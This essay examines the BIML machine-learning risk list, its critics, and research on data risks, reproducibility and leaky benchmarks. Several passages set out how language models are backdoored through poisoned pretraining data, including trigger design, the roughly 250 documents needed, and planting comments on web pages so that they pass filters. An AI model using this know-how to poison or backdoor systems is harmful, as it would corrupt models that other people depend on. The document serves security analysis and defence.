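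The numbers in the risk labels are safer to treat as identifiers than as ranks. The group also wrote that they had ranked the risks within each component, and Dark Reading repeated this. That would mean the numbers run from most to least serious, but this order does not match the top ten. The entry [data:7:online] comes last among the dataset risks but is part of the third-ranked risk overall, while the four entries just before it are absent from the top ten.

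The missing ranking method matters because McGraw and colleagues told engineers to deal with one or two major problems first, then work through the others in order of severity until the remaining risk is acceptable to the business. Engineers would have to work out that order for their own system. A hospital and an advertising company might both start from the top ten, but the hospital would probably move data confidentiality well above fifth place.

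### How the group arrived at the list

McGraw and colleagues cited McGraw's 2006 chapter but did not say which steps of its procedure they had carried out.

The nine-component diagram is clearly the one-page overview that procedure starts with. The group also marked known attacks on the diagram, as an analyst would in attack resistance analysis, but only after listing the risks. They discussed borrowed code, public datasets and outside tools such as Google's TensorFlow, the usual subjects of weakness analysis, though much of this appears in a separate part on design principles. They described nothing resembling ambiguity analysis, the step meant to find new problems. They did not mention analysts working separately, or a disagreement that led them to a risk. Ambiguity analysis would also have been harder with a generic system, because there was no existing design to check when analysts disagreed.

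Much of the list may have come from research papers. In *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), McGraw recalled that the group started by reading recent papers and then decided to write something down. Many of the entries cite papers. Six outside readers commented on drafts, but McGraw and colleagues did not say what changed as a result.

McGraw's 2006 complaint about improvised methods also applies to the BIML list. Another team could draw the same nine components, spend several months on them and list 50 risks or 120, and no one could tell whether the difference came from the method or the people.

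### Shostack's critique

The month after BIML published its analysis, Adam Shostack, who had practised threat modelling at Microsoft, reviewed it in *Threat Model Thursday* (2020), a series about published threat models on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He called the work an important step and named the list the BIML-78. He also explained why he found the work hard to use.

Some of the risks were hard to tell apart. The raw data list has separate entries for data confidentiality and storage, but Shostack would have expected confidentiality to include storage, and he could not tell which issues belonged where. Better names would have helped, because the text of the entries does distinguish them. The first mostly concerns secrets that training builds into a model, and the second concerns who can access the stored data.

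Some of the 78 risks overlap. Feedback loops have three entries, under raw data, inputs and outputs. The two entries called "inscrutability", under inference and outputs, begin with almost the same words. McGraw and colleagues noted that many data risks apply almost directly to inputs. A team that goes through the whole list will discuss some problems several times, and the number 78 depends partly on how the group divided them.

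Shostack also thought the entries were too unlike one another. Text encoding seemed to him like something an attacker could do, storage like something that could go wrong, and legal trouble like the effect of something having gone wrong. Some of the names also puzzled him, such as "trustworthiness" for tampering with input data. McGraw and colleagues held that no unreliable or fragile system can be secure. That is a good reason to list engineering mistakes alongside attacks, but it doesn't justify mixing causes with their effects. An engineer can remove copyrighted text from a dataset, for example, but she wouldn't know to do so from reading "legal" on a list of risks.

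Shostack also noted that BIML had analyzed processes and external entities but not the data flows between them. He thought including the flows would have made the overlaps less troubling but the list even more repetitive, because the same kind of tampering can happen at many points.

Flows matter because some flaws lie between components. In the web application described earlier, the password was exposed on its way from one server to the next, and an analyst who looked only inside the boxes could miss that. BIML did not go through the diagram arrow by arrow, but it covered a few cases of this kind. The entry [output:1:direct] is about someone who gets between a system and the recipient of its answers, and [system:7:data integrity] is about tampering with data that travel between distant components.

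Shostack was also unsure how to use the list. Engineers can remember the six categories of STRIDE and work through them in a session, but the BIML-78 looked to him more like a library, and he wondered whether the plan was for senior engineers to discuss the threats in a set of meetings. McGraw and colleagues had told readers to map their system onto the nine components, consider the risks of each, and use the list as a reference. They admitted that the list was "somewhat dauntingly large". They did not say who should take part, how long the analysis should take or what the result should look like, and they included no finished example.

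He concluded that the work was more useful as an analysis than as an analytic tool, although someone could build a tool from its core. The group had described it similarly, as a baseline for more detailed work on specific systems.

The top ten risks come explicitly from the list of 78 and carry its labels. Shostack missed this when he complained about three lists (the top ten, the 78 and the ten system-wide risks) and asked the group to say how they were connected. He later added a correction with an apology. The correction did not mention the system-wide risks, which would bring the total to 88 if counted separately, as he had done.

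Shostack called all these problems challenges, "not fatal flaws", and pointed out that people could test them. BIML had named three audiences: machine learning engineers, security practitioners, and people who already worked on machine learning security. He suspected that the list would work best for the third group, which would make it less useful to the engineers who build the systems.

### A later survey and a card game

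Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, reviewed 141 papers on attacks and secure development. They judged that BIML's results could serve as a framework for risk analysis, but that the work "lacks an in-depth consideration to design, implement and field" such systems. McGraw and colleagues had offered the list to engineers designing, implementing and fielding their own systems, so the criticism concerned something close to its stated purpose.

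Chen and Babar did not elaborate, but their own survey suggests what they found missing. It divides a system's life into five stages, from problem definition to maintenance. None of BIML's nine components corresponds to the first or last stage, so the list has no obvious place for risks such as choosing the wrong task or failing to monitor a system after release. The survey also covers attacks through hardware, such as reconstructing a model from the unencrypted traffic to and from a graphics processor, whereas BIML had left most attacks on infrastructure aside. It also describes a method by Wilhjelm and Younis that combines data-flow diagrams and STRIDE with collections of known attacks at the requirements stage. That method covers the data flows that Shostack had found missing from BIML's analysis.

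Chen and Babar also reprinted BIML's top ten risks and claimed that their own taxonomy covered and extended them. This is doubtful, because their taxonomy has only three groups (attacks on data, on models and on the surrounding system), and irreproducible results, which are on BIML's list, do not belong in any of them.

Neither Shostack nor the survey tested the list on anyone. The nearest thing to a test was a card game, *Elevation of MLsec* (Sørensen, 2024). Shostack had joked that the BIML-78 obviously needed a deck, after noticing that his own threat-modelling game, Elevation of Privilege, also had 78 threat cards. To fit a standard deck of 52 cards, Sørensen reduced the material to 48 risks and four wildcards. He regrouped the nine components and the system-wide risks into four suits (datasets, inputs, model and outputs) and added some risks from other lists. The game helps players identify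 risks but offers no controls.

Sørensen tried the game on 39 Norwegian university students of information technology, in their first to third years. They played for an hour in groups of seven or eight, although the game is meant for three to six players. Afterwards, 26 of them gave feedback in an anonymous poll. Six responses were that the game was instructive, five that it was fun or engaging, and six that the rules had not been explained well enough. The poll did not measure how many risks the students found in a system, or whether they found more than they would have with STRIDE or with no list. Sørensen warned that the results might not carry over to industry, and left tests with machine learning and security practitioners for future work.

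## Risks in data and its preparation

McGraw and colleagues wrote that they were going "out on a limb" in ranking data as the greatest security concern in a machine learning system. They reasoned that anyone who controls the data can influence what the system learns to do. In Dark Reading's *Expert Insights*, McGraw attributed 60% or more of the overall security risk to the datasets on which a system trains, tests and runs, and the rest to the algorithm, the source code and other technical parts. He gave the figure as his own view. Such different risks have no common unit, so the figure mainly shows how strongly he believes that data is the largest source of risk.

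The claim is easier to examine one mechanism at a time. For each one, an engineer can ask whether better data would have prevented the problem or whether the problem depended on how the developers trained the model.

By a rough count, seven of the 28 risks in the three data components arise only from attacks, 13 arise without an attacker, and eight can arise either way. For example, a deliberate or accidental network delay can disrupt a system that depends on when data arrive. The table covers the main mechanisms.

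| Mechanism | Main entries | Does it need an attacker? | Control offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | data:1 | Yes | None of its own; general advice to protect and screen data |
| Confidential data in the model | raw:1 | Yes, to extract the data | Make extraction expensive |
| Misleading features and metadata | raw:9, raw:10 | No, but an attacker can tamper with metadata | None of their own; general advice to check that data represent the problem |
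| Feedback loops | raw:8 | No | Look for loops and avoid them |
| Entangled data | raw:9 | No | None of its own; general advice to keep datasets under version control |
| Encoding, normalisation and annotation errors | raw:5, raw:6, raw:7, assembly:1, assembly:2, assembly:3 | No, but an annotator can mislabel data on purpose | Review the representation by hand (raw:6 only) |
| Deletion from a trained model | raw:4 | No | None |

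### Poisoning

The entry [data:1:poisoning] covers all three data components, and its main advice is to ask what fraction of the training data an attacker can control. If the risk depends on that fraction, large datasets are safer than small ones, because an attacker who can plant 1,000 documents controls 1% of a collection of 100,000 but only 0.001% of a collection of 100 million.

To test this assumption, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models generally trained on proportionally more text. The researchers tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The attack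 succeeded if the trained model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The fraction of poisoned text was therefore a misleading measure of risk, since it was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model and the attack still worked. The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

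This is good evidence for BIML's emphasis on data, since a few hundred documents had much the same effect on very different models. However, the backdoors were simple, and Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, described the behaviours as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

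Two studies tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive clean later training, with different results. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a competitor. After clean instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors survived clean later training and grew stronger as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A general bias towards a company may be easier to train away than a response to a specific trigger, because ordinary training examples rarely contain the trigger.

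The fraction still matters when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models with and without corrupted text and found that the damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the share of corrupted text, and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text. C and a are constants fitted to the results, and both varied with model size and training length. In a simple smooth theory, a would be 2, because a little corrupted text shifts the learned parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the error rises from its minimum with the square of that shift. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers. Halder and colleagues traced such exponents in a simplified model to data in which rare examples carry much of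 the information. They offered a related explanation for language models only as a hypothesis.

The theorem by Kearns and others, which limits the share of examples an attacker may control, also concerns a model's overall error. A backdoor hardly changes that error because its trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text. An engineer therefore needs to ask BIML's question to assess sabotage, and to ask how many documents an attacker could get into the training set to assess backdoors.

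Graf and colleagues estimated this for an attacker who posts comments on public web pages. They simulated the attack on pages from a large web archive and multiplied three proportions:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived when the page was converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to clean web data. To get 250 documents into a training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues thought an attacker could do this with automated posting.

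McGraw and colleagues offered no control specifically for poisoning. They advised engineers to screen data for anomalies and to protect their data sources if they can, which is impossible for the public web. The filters in the simulation removed most of the planted comments, but they removed ordinary comments at a similar rate, letting through 7.2% of them. The filters selected for quality, and the planted comments were about as well written as the rest. BIML's entry [assembly:6:filter] covers attackers who learn how a filter works and design their input around it. Graf and colleagues assumed that attackers can do this, since developers publish many of their filtering tools.

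### Confidential data inside the model

Training leaves traces of the data in a model's parameters, so restricting access to the dataset afterward does not fully protect it. BIML lists this risk as [raw:1:data confidentiality] and cites *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri et al., 2016).

Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain illness and lets outsiders query it. An insurer who has a customer's record but doesn't know her diagnosis could learn it by finding out whether the record was in the training set. Shokri and colleagues showed how to do this in three steps:

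1. The attacker collects similar records and trains several "shadow" models that imitate the hospital's model.
2. He queries each shadow model with records from its own training set and with records it has never processed, and labels the outputs "in" and "out".
3. He trains another model to tell the two kinds of output apart, then applies it to the hospital model's output for the customer's record.

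The method works because similar models trained on similar data behave alike, so the attacker can practise on shadow models, whose training data he knows. An attacker can also skip the shadow models and treat high confidence from the target model as a sign of membership. According to *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), this is nearly as accurate as the full method.

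Language models are harder targets because imitating them takes so much computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to find out how well a strong attack could do. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random training example higher than a random outside example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained in a typical way, with each example processed once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The attack beat guessing but would have been weak evidence that any one person's data was used in training.

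Training on the same data twice raised the risk. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data. It rose to 0.744 when Hayes and colleagues trained the same kind of model twice on half the data, keeping the total amount of training the same. BIML lists confidentiality under data, but the difference here came largely from the developers' training schedule. An engineer who reads only the data entries could miss the easiest precaution, which is to avoid training on sensitive records more often than necessary.

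Membership inference is also a limited test of confidentiality. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well it succeeds and how well attacks extract training text from a model. A hospital whose model resisted membership inference would still need to check whether the model could reproduce a patient's notes.

BIML's control for this risk is to design the system so that extraction is expensive. Elsewhere in the report, McGraw and colleagues suggested removing identifying details from the data and logging queries so that operators can stop suspicious combinations of them. They also recommended looking into *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can influence a result. They described it in words, but the standard definition is short. A randomised algorithm M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's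 record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε is the privacy parameter, not the error rate or poison rate above, and δ is a small allowance for failure. When both are close to zero, the algorithm's results have almost the same distribution with or without the person's record.

Adding random noise to a published count can achieve this. One patient changes a hospital's count of diabetics by at most 1, so the hospital can add noise from a Laplace distribution whose probability density falls by a factor of e^ε for each step of 1 away from the centre. Any published figure is then at most e^ε times as likely with the patient as without her, and δ is zero. For a trained model, developers can limit how far any one example moves the parameters and add noise to each update.

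McGraw and colleagues wrote that an observer of a differentially private result cannot determine whether it used a particular person's data. The definition guarantees this only when ε is small. When δ is zero, an attacker who initially puts the chance that a record was in the dataset at 50% can use the result to raise that estimate to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is about 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and over 99% for ε = 5. A developer who claims differential privacy without stating ε has therefore guaranteed very little.

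The differential privacy guarantee also applies to only one record at a time. If the same secret occurs in 50 records, the bound for all of them together is 50ε, which is much weaker. The guarantee doesn't hide general facts either. A model can still learn that smoking causes cancer and apply this to a smoker who was never in the dataset. McGraw and colleagues warned that a useful model has to reveal something about its training data.

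### Misleading features and metadata

A model can give correct answers by relying on an irrelevant feature, then fail when that feature no longer matches the answer. BIML's best-known example is a classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies that detected snow instead. McGraw and colleagues mention it under [raw:9:data entanglement] as a "false feature".

For *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies to test whether people could spot that it was bad. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

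Researchers showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course ten answers from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight were correct, but the classifier mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted it to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible explanation for its answers. After the students saw which parts of each image had influenced the answer, only three still trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. There was no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without this information.

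The experiment shows how easily trained people overlook a false feature, but not how often such features arise by accident, because the researchers planted this one. Another result in the same paper gets less attention but is better evidence on that question. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier on a standard collection of online posts to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0% on test posts from the same collection but only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier had relied on features such as authors' names and message headers. When the researchers removed many of these by hand, its score on the original test fell to 88.6%, but its score on the web pages rose to 69.0%.

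BIML calls this risk [raw:10:metadata], in which information attached to the data seems useful but makes the model worse at its real task. McGraw and colleagues illustrated it with an invented example in which the dog pictures are high-resolution stock photographs and the cat pictures come from Facebook. The posts are a real case, and they support the claim that data matter more than the algorithm, since the researchers improved the classifier by changing only its data.

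The posts also reveal a problem with one of BIML's controls. McGraw and colleagues advised engineers to use mathematical methods to ensure that the training, validation and test sets are similar. The posts met this standard, but the same names and headers occurred in both the training and test sets, so using them raised the classifier's test score. McGraw and colleagues described the risk itself, [data:3:disimilarity], more carefully, warning that a test set unlike the system's future inputs cannot measure true performance. Testing on data from another source, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, comes closer to what engineers need.

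All of these problems can arise without an attacker, but an attacker can also exploit them. For example, someone who knows that a filter trusts certain message headers can forge those headers.

### Feedback loops

Machine translation is BIML's example of [raw:8:looping], in which a system's output becomes its own training data. A company trains a translation system on web pages in two languages. Website owners use the system to translate their pages, and the company later collects those translations as if people had written them. The next version then learns the previous version's mistakes. The mechanism is plausible, but McGraw and colleagues cited no source for their report that this had happened to Google Translate. They called it a rumour in the risk entry and a fact in the control.

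Repeated copying also loses rare material. Take a very simple model that reproduces phrases at the rate at which they occur in its training text. A phrase appears in one sentence in every 1,000, and developers train the next model on 1,000 sentences written by the first. The probability that the phrase is missing from all of them is

(1 − 1/1000)^1000 ≈ 0.37

If a model can only repeat phrases from its training data and is trained on another model's output, it can never produce a phrase missing from that output. Neither can any later model trained only on the text it generates. Rare phrases disappear, so the text becomes more uniform with each generation. Real language models can combine words in new ways, so they lose phrases less mechanically, but they still tend to lose what is rare in their data. Researchers call severe cases "model collapse". If developers keep the original text in the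 training data, the rare phrases remain available.

By 2026 some developers were deliberately training on web pages rewritten by a model. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed crude poison such as gibberish, but that about two-thirds of the claims planted to change a model's beliefs survived with their meaning intact.

BIML recommends looking for feedback loops and avoiding them. This is feasible within a company, where engineers can trace which datasets contain a system's output, but much harder on the public web. McGraw and colleagues acknowledged that a loop may arise without the engineers' knowledge if both the output and the data sources are public. A company could keep records of its own output and exclude matches, but it has no such records for its competitors' systems. In its later work on language models, BIML gave the problem more prominence and called it "recursive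 pollution".

Feedback loops can also form without copied text. A junk mail filter hides the messages it rejects, so users rarely see or correct its false alarms. If the developers count every uncorrected decision as right, the filter's mistakes become labels for the next round of training. Searching the data for copied output would not find this loop, so an engineer would have to notice it in the design.

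### Entangled data

The entry on entangled data, [raw:9:data entanglement], draws on Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015). *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* applied the concept of technical debt, the future work engineers take on by choosing a quick solution now, to machine learning. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning makes it easy to build something useful quickly, but that real systems commonly incur massive maintenance costs afterwards. The causes they listed include entanglement, hidden feedback loops, dependence on data, and undeclared consumers, which are other systems that use a model's output without its owners knowing.

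In an entangled model, the value of each parameter depends on the others, so engineers can't safely change one input and leave the rest alone. For example, a small junk mail filter might be trained on data in which the words "free" and "offer" nearly always occur together in junk. Training gives each word 2 points, and the filter rejects any message that scores more than 3. If the data supplier then stops recording "free", messages with both words score only 2 and get through, although nothing about "offer" has changed. If the developers had trained the filter without "free" from the start, "offer" might have received all 4 points.

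Some upstream changes are easy to catch. If a hospital switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a normal body temperature goes from 37 to 98.6, and a range check, one of the general screening steps McGraw and colleagues recommended, will flag the change. A change of meaning is harder to detect. If "0" used to mean that a patient had never smoked and now means that nobody asked, every value is still in range, and the model will underestimate the risk for some smokers.

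BIML has no control specifically for entanglement. It recommends keeping datasets under version control, which would help engineers find out when data changed. In the risk entry, it also advises them to know which parts of their data may change. Neither recommendation helps much when the data come from another organisation that changes its coding without notice.

Sculley and colleagues were writing about maintenance costs, but McGraw and colleagues included entanglement in a security analysis. The connection to security is reasonable but indirect. Owners who can't predict how a small change will affect their system may also overlook a malicious change. However, most of the harm from entanglement comes from ordinary updates, so companies have reason to control it even if nobody attacks them.

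### Encoding, normalisation and annotation errors

Someone must choose how to represent data before a model can learn from them, and every representation leaves something out. BIML covers this problem in several entries. [raw:6:representation] concerns whether the chosen form is rich enough for the task; many image formats, for instance, discard detail to save space. [raw:7:text encoding] covers what happens when a system designed for one character set receives text in another. Under [assembly:1:encoding integrity], McGraw and colleagues gave the example of converting Spanish text to ASCII, a character set without accents, which turns "papá" (dad) into "papa" (potato). No later step can recover the original word from the letters alone.

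Normalisation makes data uniform, for example by resizing all photographs to the same width. According to the entry [assembly:3:normalize], this can make a hard problem misleadingly easy or destroy the feature the model needs. If engineers crop and resize photographs of fish so that every fish fills the frame, the model can no longer use length to distinguish young fish from adults. It may use the background instead, as the husky classifier did.

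Data selection can also introduce errors. Under [raw:5:encoding integrity], McGraw and colleagues warned that poorly designed datasets can build racist assumptions into facial recognition systems. Under [data:5:dataset weak rep], they described a model that sorts documents by topic after training on English text with a little Spanish. It puts all the Spanish documents into one group, whether they are about football or tax law, because their language distinguishes them more strongly than their topics do.

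BIML considers annotation, the labelling of examples, open to both mistakes and attacks. An attacker can introduce their own bias through the labels [assembly:2:annotation]. In an example from [data:6:supervisor], someone labels every tank in a satellite photograph as two tanks. The model would learn to double its counts, and its test results would look excellent if the same person had labelled the test set.

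The only specific control in this group is for representation. McGraw and colleagues recommended reviewing it by hand, rechecking it from time to time, and considering what it discards. They offered no specific control for annotation, but two people could label the same sample separately and compare the results, much as analysts do in ambiguity analysis. This would reveal careless labelling and a lone saboteur, but it would miss a mistake in the instructions they both follow.

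These errors fit BIML's central claim best, because a better learning algorithm cannot restore an accent or a fish's length once the data no longer contain it. They are also the risks least like conventional security problems. The argument that data are the main security concern therefore depends partly on BIML's broad definition of risk, which includes reliability.

### Deleting data from a trained model

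A person may have a legal right to have her data deleted, for instance under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Her record is simple to remove from a dataset, but its influence is hard to remove from a model that has already trained on it, because training spreads that influence across many parameters. McGraw and colleagues described this problem under [raw:4:legal], along with copyrighted material and images that are illegal to possess. They suggested that the learned parameters themselves might become legally encumbered.

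The straightforward solution is to remove the record and retrain the model from scratch. McGraw and colleagues considered this expensive and often infeasible, and they listed no control. Developers can reduce the retraining needed if they plan for deletion in advance. For example, they might divide the data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions by vote. Deleting a record then requires retraining only one model, but each model learns from less data and may be less accurate. Engineers have to choose this structure before training, so a design review should cover deletion.

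Differential privacy partly helps. If ε and δ are very small, a model trained with the person's record is statistically almost the same as one trained without it, so there is little influence to remove. Whether that would satisfy a regulator is a legal question. Membership inference is of limited use for checking deletion. When an attack has an AUC below 0.7, its failure to detect a record is weak evidence that the record no longer influences the model.

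The same difficulty arises when developers find planted documents after a poisoning attack and want to undo their effect. Graf and colleagues pointed out that this may also require retraining from scratch. To identify the documents, the developers would need a good history of their datasets, which is one reason to follow BIML's advice to use version control. But version control preserves old copies, so a record that someone has asked the company to delete may remain in the history unless engineers also remove it there.

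## Risks in training, in operation and in the surrounding system

Fifty-one of the 79 entries on BIML's list fall outside the three data components. They cover training, testing and running a model, and building it into a larger system. Some are attacks on a finished system, while others make problems harder to notice because nobody can repeat a result or trust a test score.

### Results that nobody can repeat

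Researchers often report machine learning work carelessly, as McGraw and colleagues wrote under [alg:2:reproducibility]. Papers omit important details. Some researchers tune their own system until it beats an older one that they haven't tuned. This makes an idea seem to work when it is no better than a simpler method. The group added that training often gives dramatically different results on a different GPU, the processor most developers use for training, even if the two GPUs have identical specifications.

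Differences between GPUs' results come from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101. A GPU splits a long sum among many cores and then combines the parts. According to *Verde* (2025), a paper on checking machine learning work run by someone else, such discrepancies occur even between GPUs from the same manufacturer, and differences in core count or memory make them worse.

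Small differences can grow during training because each step starts from the parameters left by the previous one. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites experiments in which Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit in a model's initial parameters and got a vastly different model. According to *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), they also found that the initial parameters, the order of the data and low-level library operations all had similar effects. The same paper describes another study, which concluded that holding one part of the hardware and software constant does little to reduce the overall variation.

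The US Software Engineering Institute has called the irreproducibility of machine learning a myth, or at least an exaggeration. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) largely agrees and cites Chen and others, who reproduced seven models exactly by recording and replaying the random choices and patching the remaining sources of variation. But exact repetition generally works only on the same kind of hardware and the same software version. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025) reports that researchers training models for computational pathology, the analysis of tissue images, had trouble with reproducibility even after taking the usual precautions.

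BIML's claim about GPUs is therefore sound if it means that the results differ, but "dramatically" is harder to support, because two models with very different parameters can have nearly the same accuracy. Such models may still disagree about individual cases, so a bank that retrains its model on new hardware could approve as many loans as before, but for different people.

McGraw and colleagues considered irreproducibility a security risk because people may have too much confidence in a system whose results nobody has been able to repeat. If training were exactly repeatable, outsiders could also check for tampering by retraining a model and seeing whether they get an identical file, as they sometimes can by rebuilding ordinary software from its published source code. Without exact repeatability, a mismatch could mean that someone tampered with the model or only that a GPU added some numbers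 in a different order. *Verde* includes a software library that keeps the order of operations the same across different hardware. For large language models, retraining would still be too expensive for most outsiders.

### Random numbers and hyperparameters

Developers use random numbers to set a model's initial parameters, shuffle its training examples and divide the data into sets. The numbers usually come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that calculates a long sequence from a starting value called the seed. A sequence that appears statistically random is enough for training, but security also requires that an opponent be unable to predict it.

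A random number generator that falls into a repeating loop can damage learning, and the wrong generator can undermine differential privacy [alg:4:randomness]. For example, if a hospital publishes a noisy count of 102.3 and an attacker can work out that the noise was +2.3, the attacker knows the true count is 100. An attacker who controls how a dataset is randomly split could also steer poisoned examples into the training set and away from the test set, where they might be noticed.

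McGraw and colleagues advised having a security specialist review any use of randomness, even if it seems harmless. A specialist might notice a conflict between reproducibility and privacy, which the group did not mention. Developers publish the random seed so that others can reproduce their training, but if the same seed also generated the noise added for privacy, anyone can subtract that noise. The two purposes therefore need separate random number generators.

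Hyperparameters can also be fragile. Many systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its error is w², which is lowest at w = 0. The slope is 2w, so with a learning rate η each step changes w to

w − η × 2w = (1 − 2η) × w

If the learning rate η is 0.4, each step reduces w to a fifth of its previous value. If η is 0.9, w overshoots zero each time but still gets closer to it. At η = 1, w alternates between two values forever, and above 1 it moves further from zero with every step. Raising the learning rate from 0.9 to 1 is therefore enough to stop the training from converging.

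BIML has separate entries for oscillation, oversensitive hyperparameters and hyperparameter tampering. McGraw and colleagues thought a hard-to-detect change to a hyperparameter would make an ideal insider attack. Since engineers choose these settings largely by trial and error, they may attribute the damage to a poor choice. The group recommended recording the reason for each setting, locking the settings, and testing how much the results change when the settings do. Such testing is easy for a small spam filter but expensive when a single training run costs millions of dollars. Developers who copy the settings of a public model run another risk, [alg:11:parameters], because an attacker may have published bad settings on purpose.

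### Overfitting

BIML's argument that overfitting makes a model easier to attack is most convincing when the training data contain noise. Suppose a bank's records include three similar loan applicants with incomes of $40,000, $40,500 and $41,000. The first and third repaid their loans, but the second fell ill and defaulted. A model that memorises these records would reject applicants with incomes close to $40,500 but accept people who earn slightly more or less. Someone in the rejected band could then get a loan by reporting an extra $500. A simpler model would not fit the single default, so it would have no such band to exploit. Noise is not the only cause of such weaknesses, because the accurate digit classifier described earlier was also easy to fool.

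The usual sign of overfitting is that a model does much better on its training data than on new examples. McGraw and colleagues noted that overfitting is harder to spot in generative models, which produce text or images instead of choosing a label. A passage copied from the training data can look like good writing. An online system may also begin to overfit after its developers finish testing it.

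Developers can also overfit to the validation set if they use it to choose among many settings. For example, 100 versions of a model might all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 1,000 validation examples, chance alone gives each measured score a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the highest score would be about 83%, even though no version was better than the others. This is one reason to keep a separate test set and use it only once, at the end.

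### Test data that leak or mislead

A test set also has to resemble the system's real work and must not give away the answers. [eval:2:bad eval data] covers accidental failures of this kind, and [eval:3:cooking the books] covers deliberate ones. A common accidental failure is data leakage, in which information the model would not have in real use creates a misleading link between its input and the answer. For example, a company that wants to predict which customers will leave might include the date of each customer's farewell letter in its data. The model would do very well in tests but be useless for current customers.

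*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 papers that had found errors in a total of 329 machine learning studies across 17 scientific fields. All 20 reported leakage among the errors. The collection was not a representative sample, so it gives a minimum number of affected studies but no estimate of how common they are.

McGraw and colleagues recommended using public datasets with well-known error rates to guard against bad evaluation data, and wrote that manipulating an evaluation is much harder when the data and results are public. Neither point accounts for training data collected from the public web, which can include a public test and its answers.

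SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well models repair software, had this problem. In each task, the model must repair a reported fault in an open-source program, and hidden tests check the repair. In 2024 OpenAI had three expert engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, and kept 500. OpenAI withdrew its support for the test in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

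OpenAI audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests checked for details that a correct repair did not need. One test required a function name that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task description did not include, and 5.1% had other problems.

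The 59.4% refers only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI had chosen because a model struggled with them, but The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied it to the whole benchmark. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, were known to be bad. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

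Leaked answers may have helped some models exceed this limit. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company considered nearly impossible, and in at least one its written reasoning used knowledge of a later release of the program. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks. All three, each from a different company, could reproduce details of some original repairs, and GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair exactly. This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the answers, but it does not show how much that raised their scores.

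The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to discredit a test on which its competitors did well. However, Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the test itself, also rates it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

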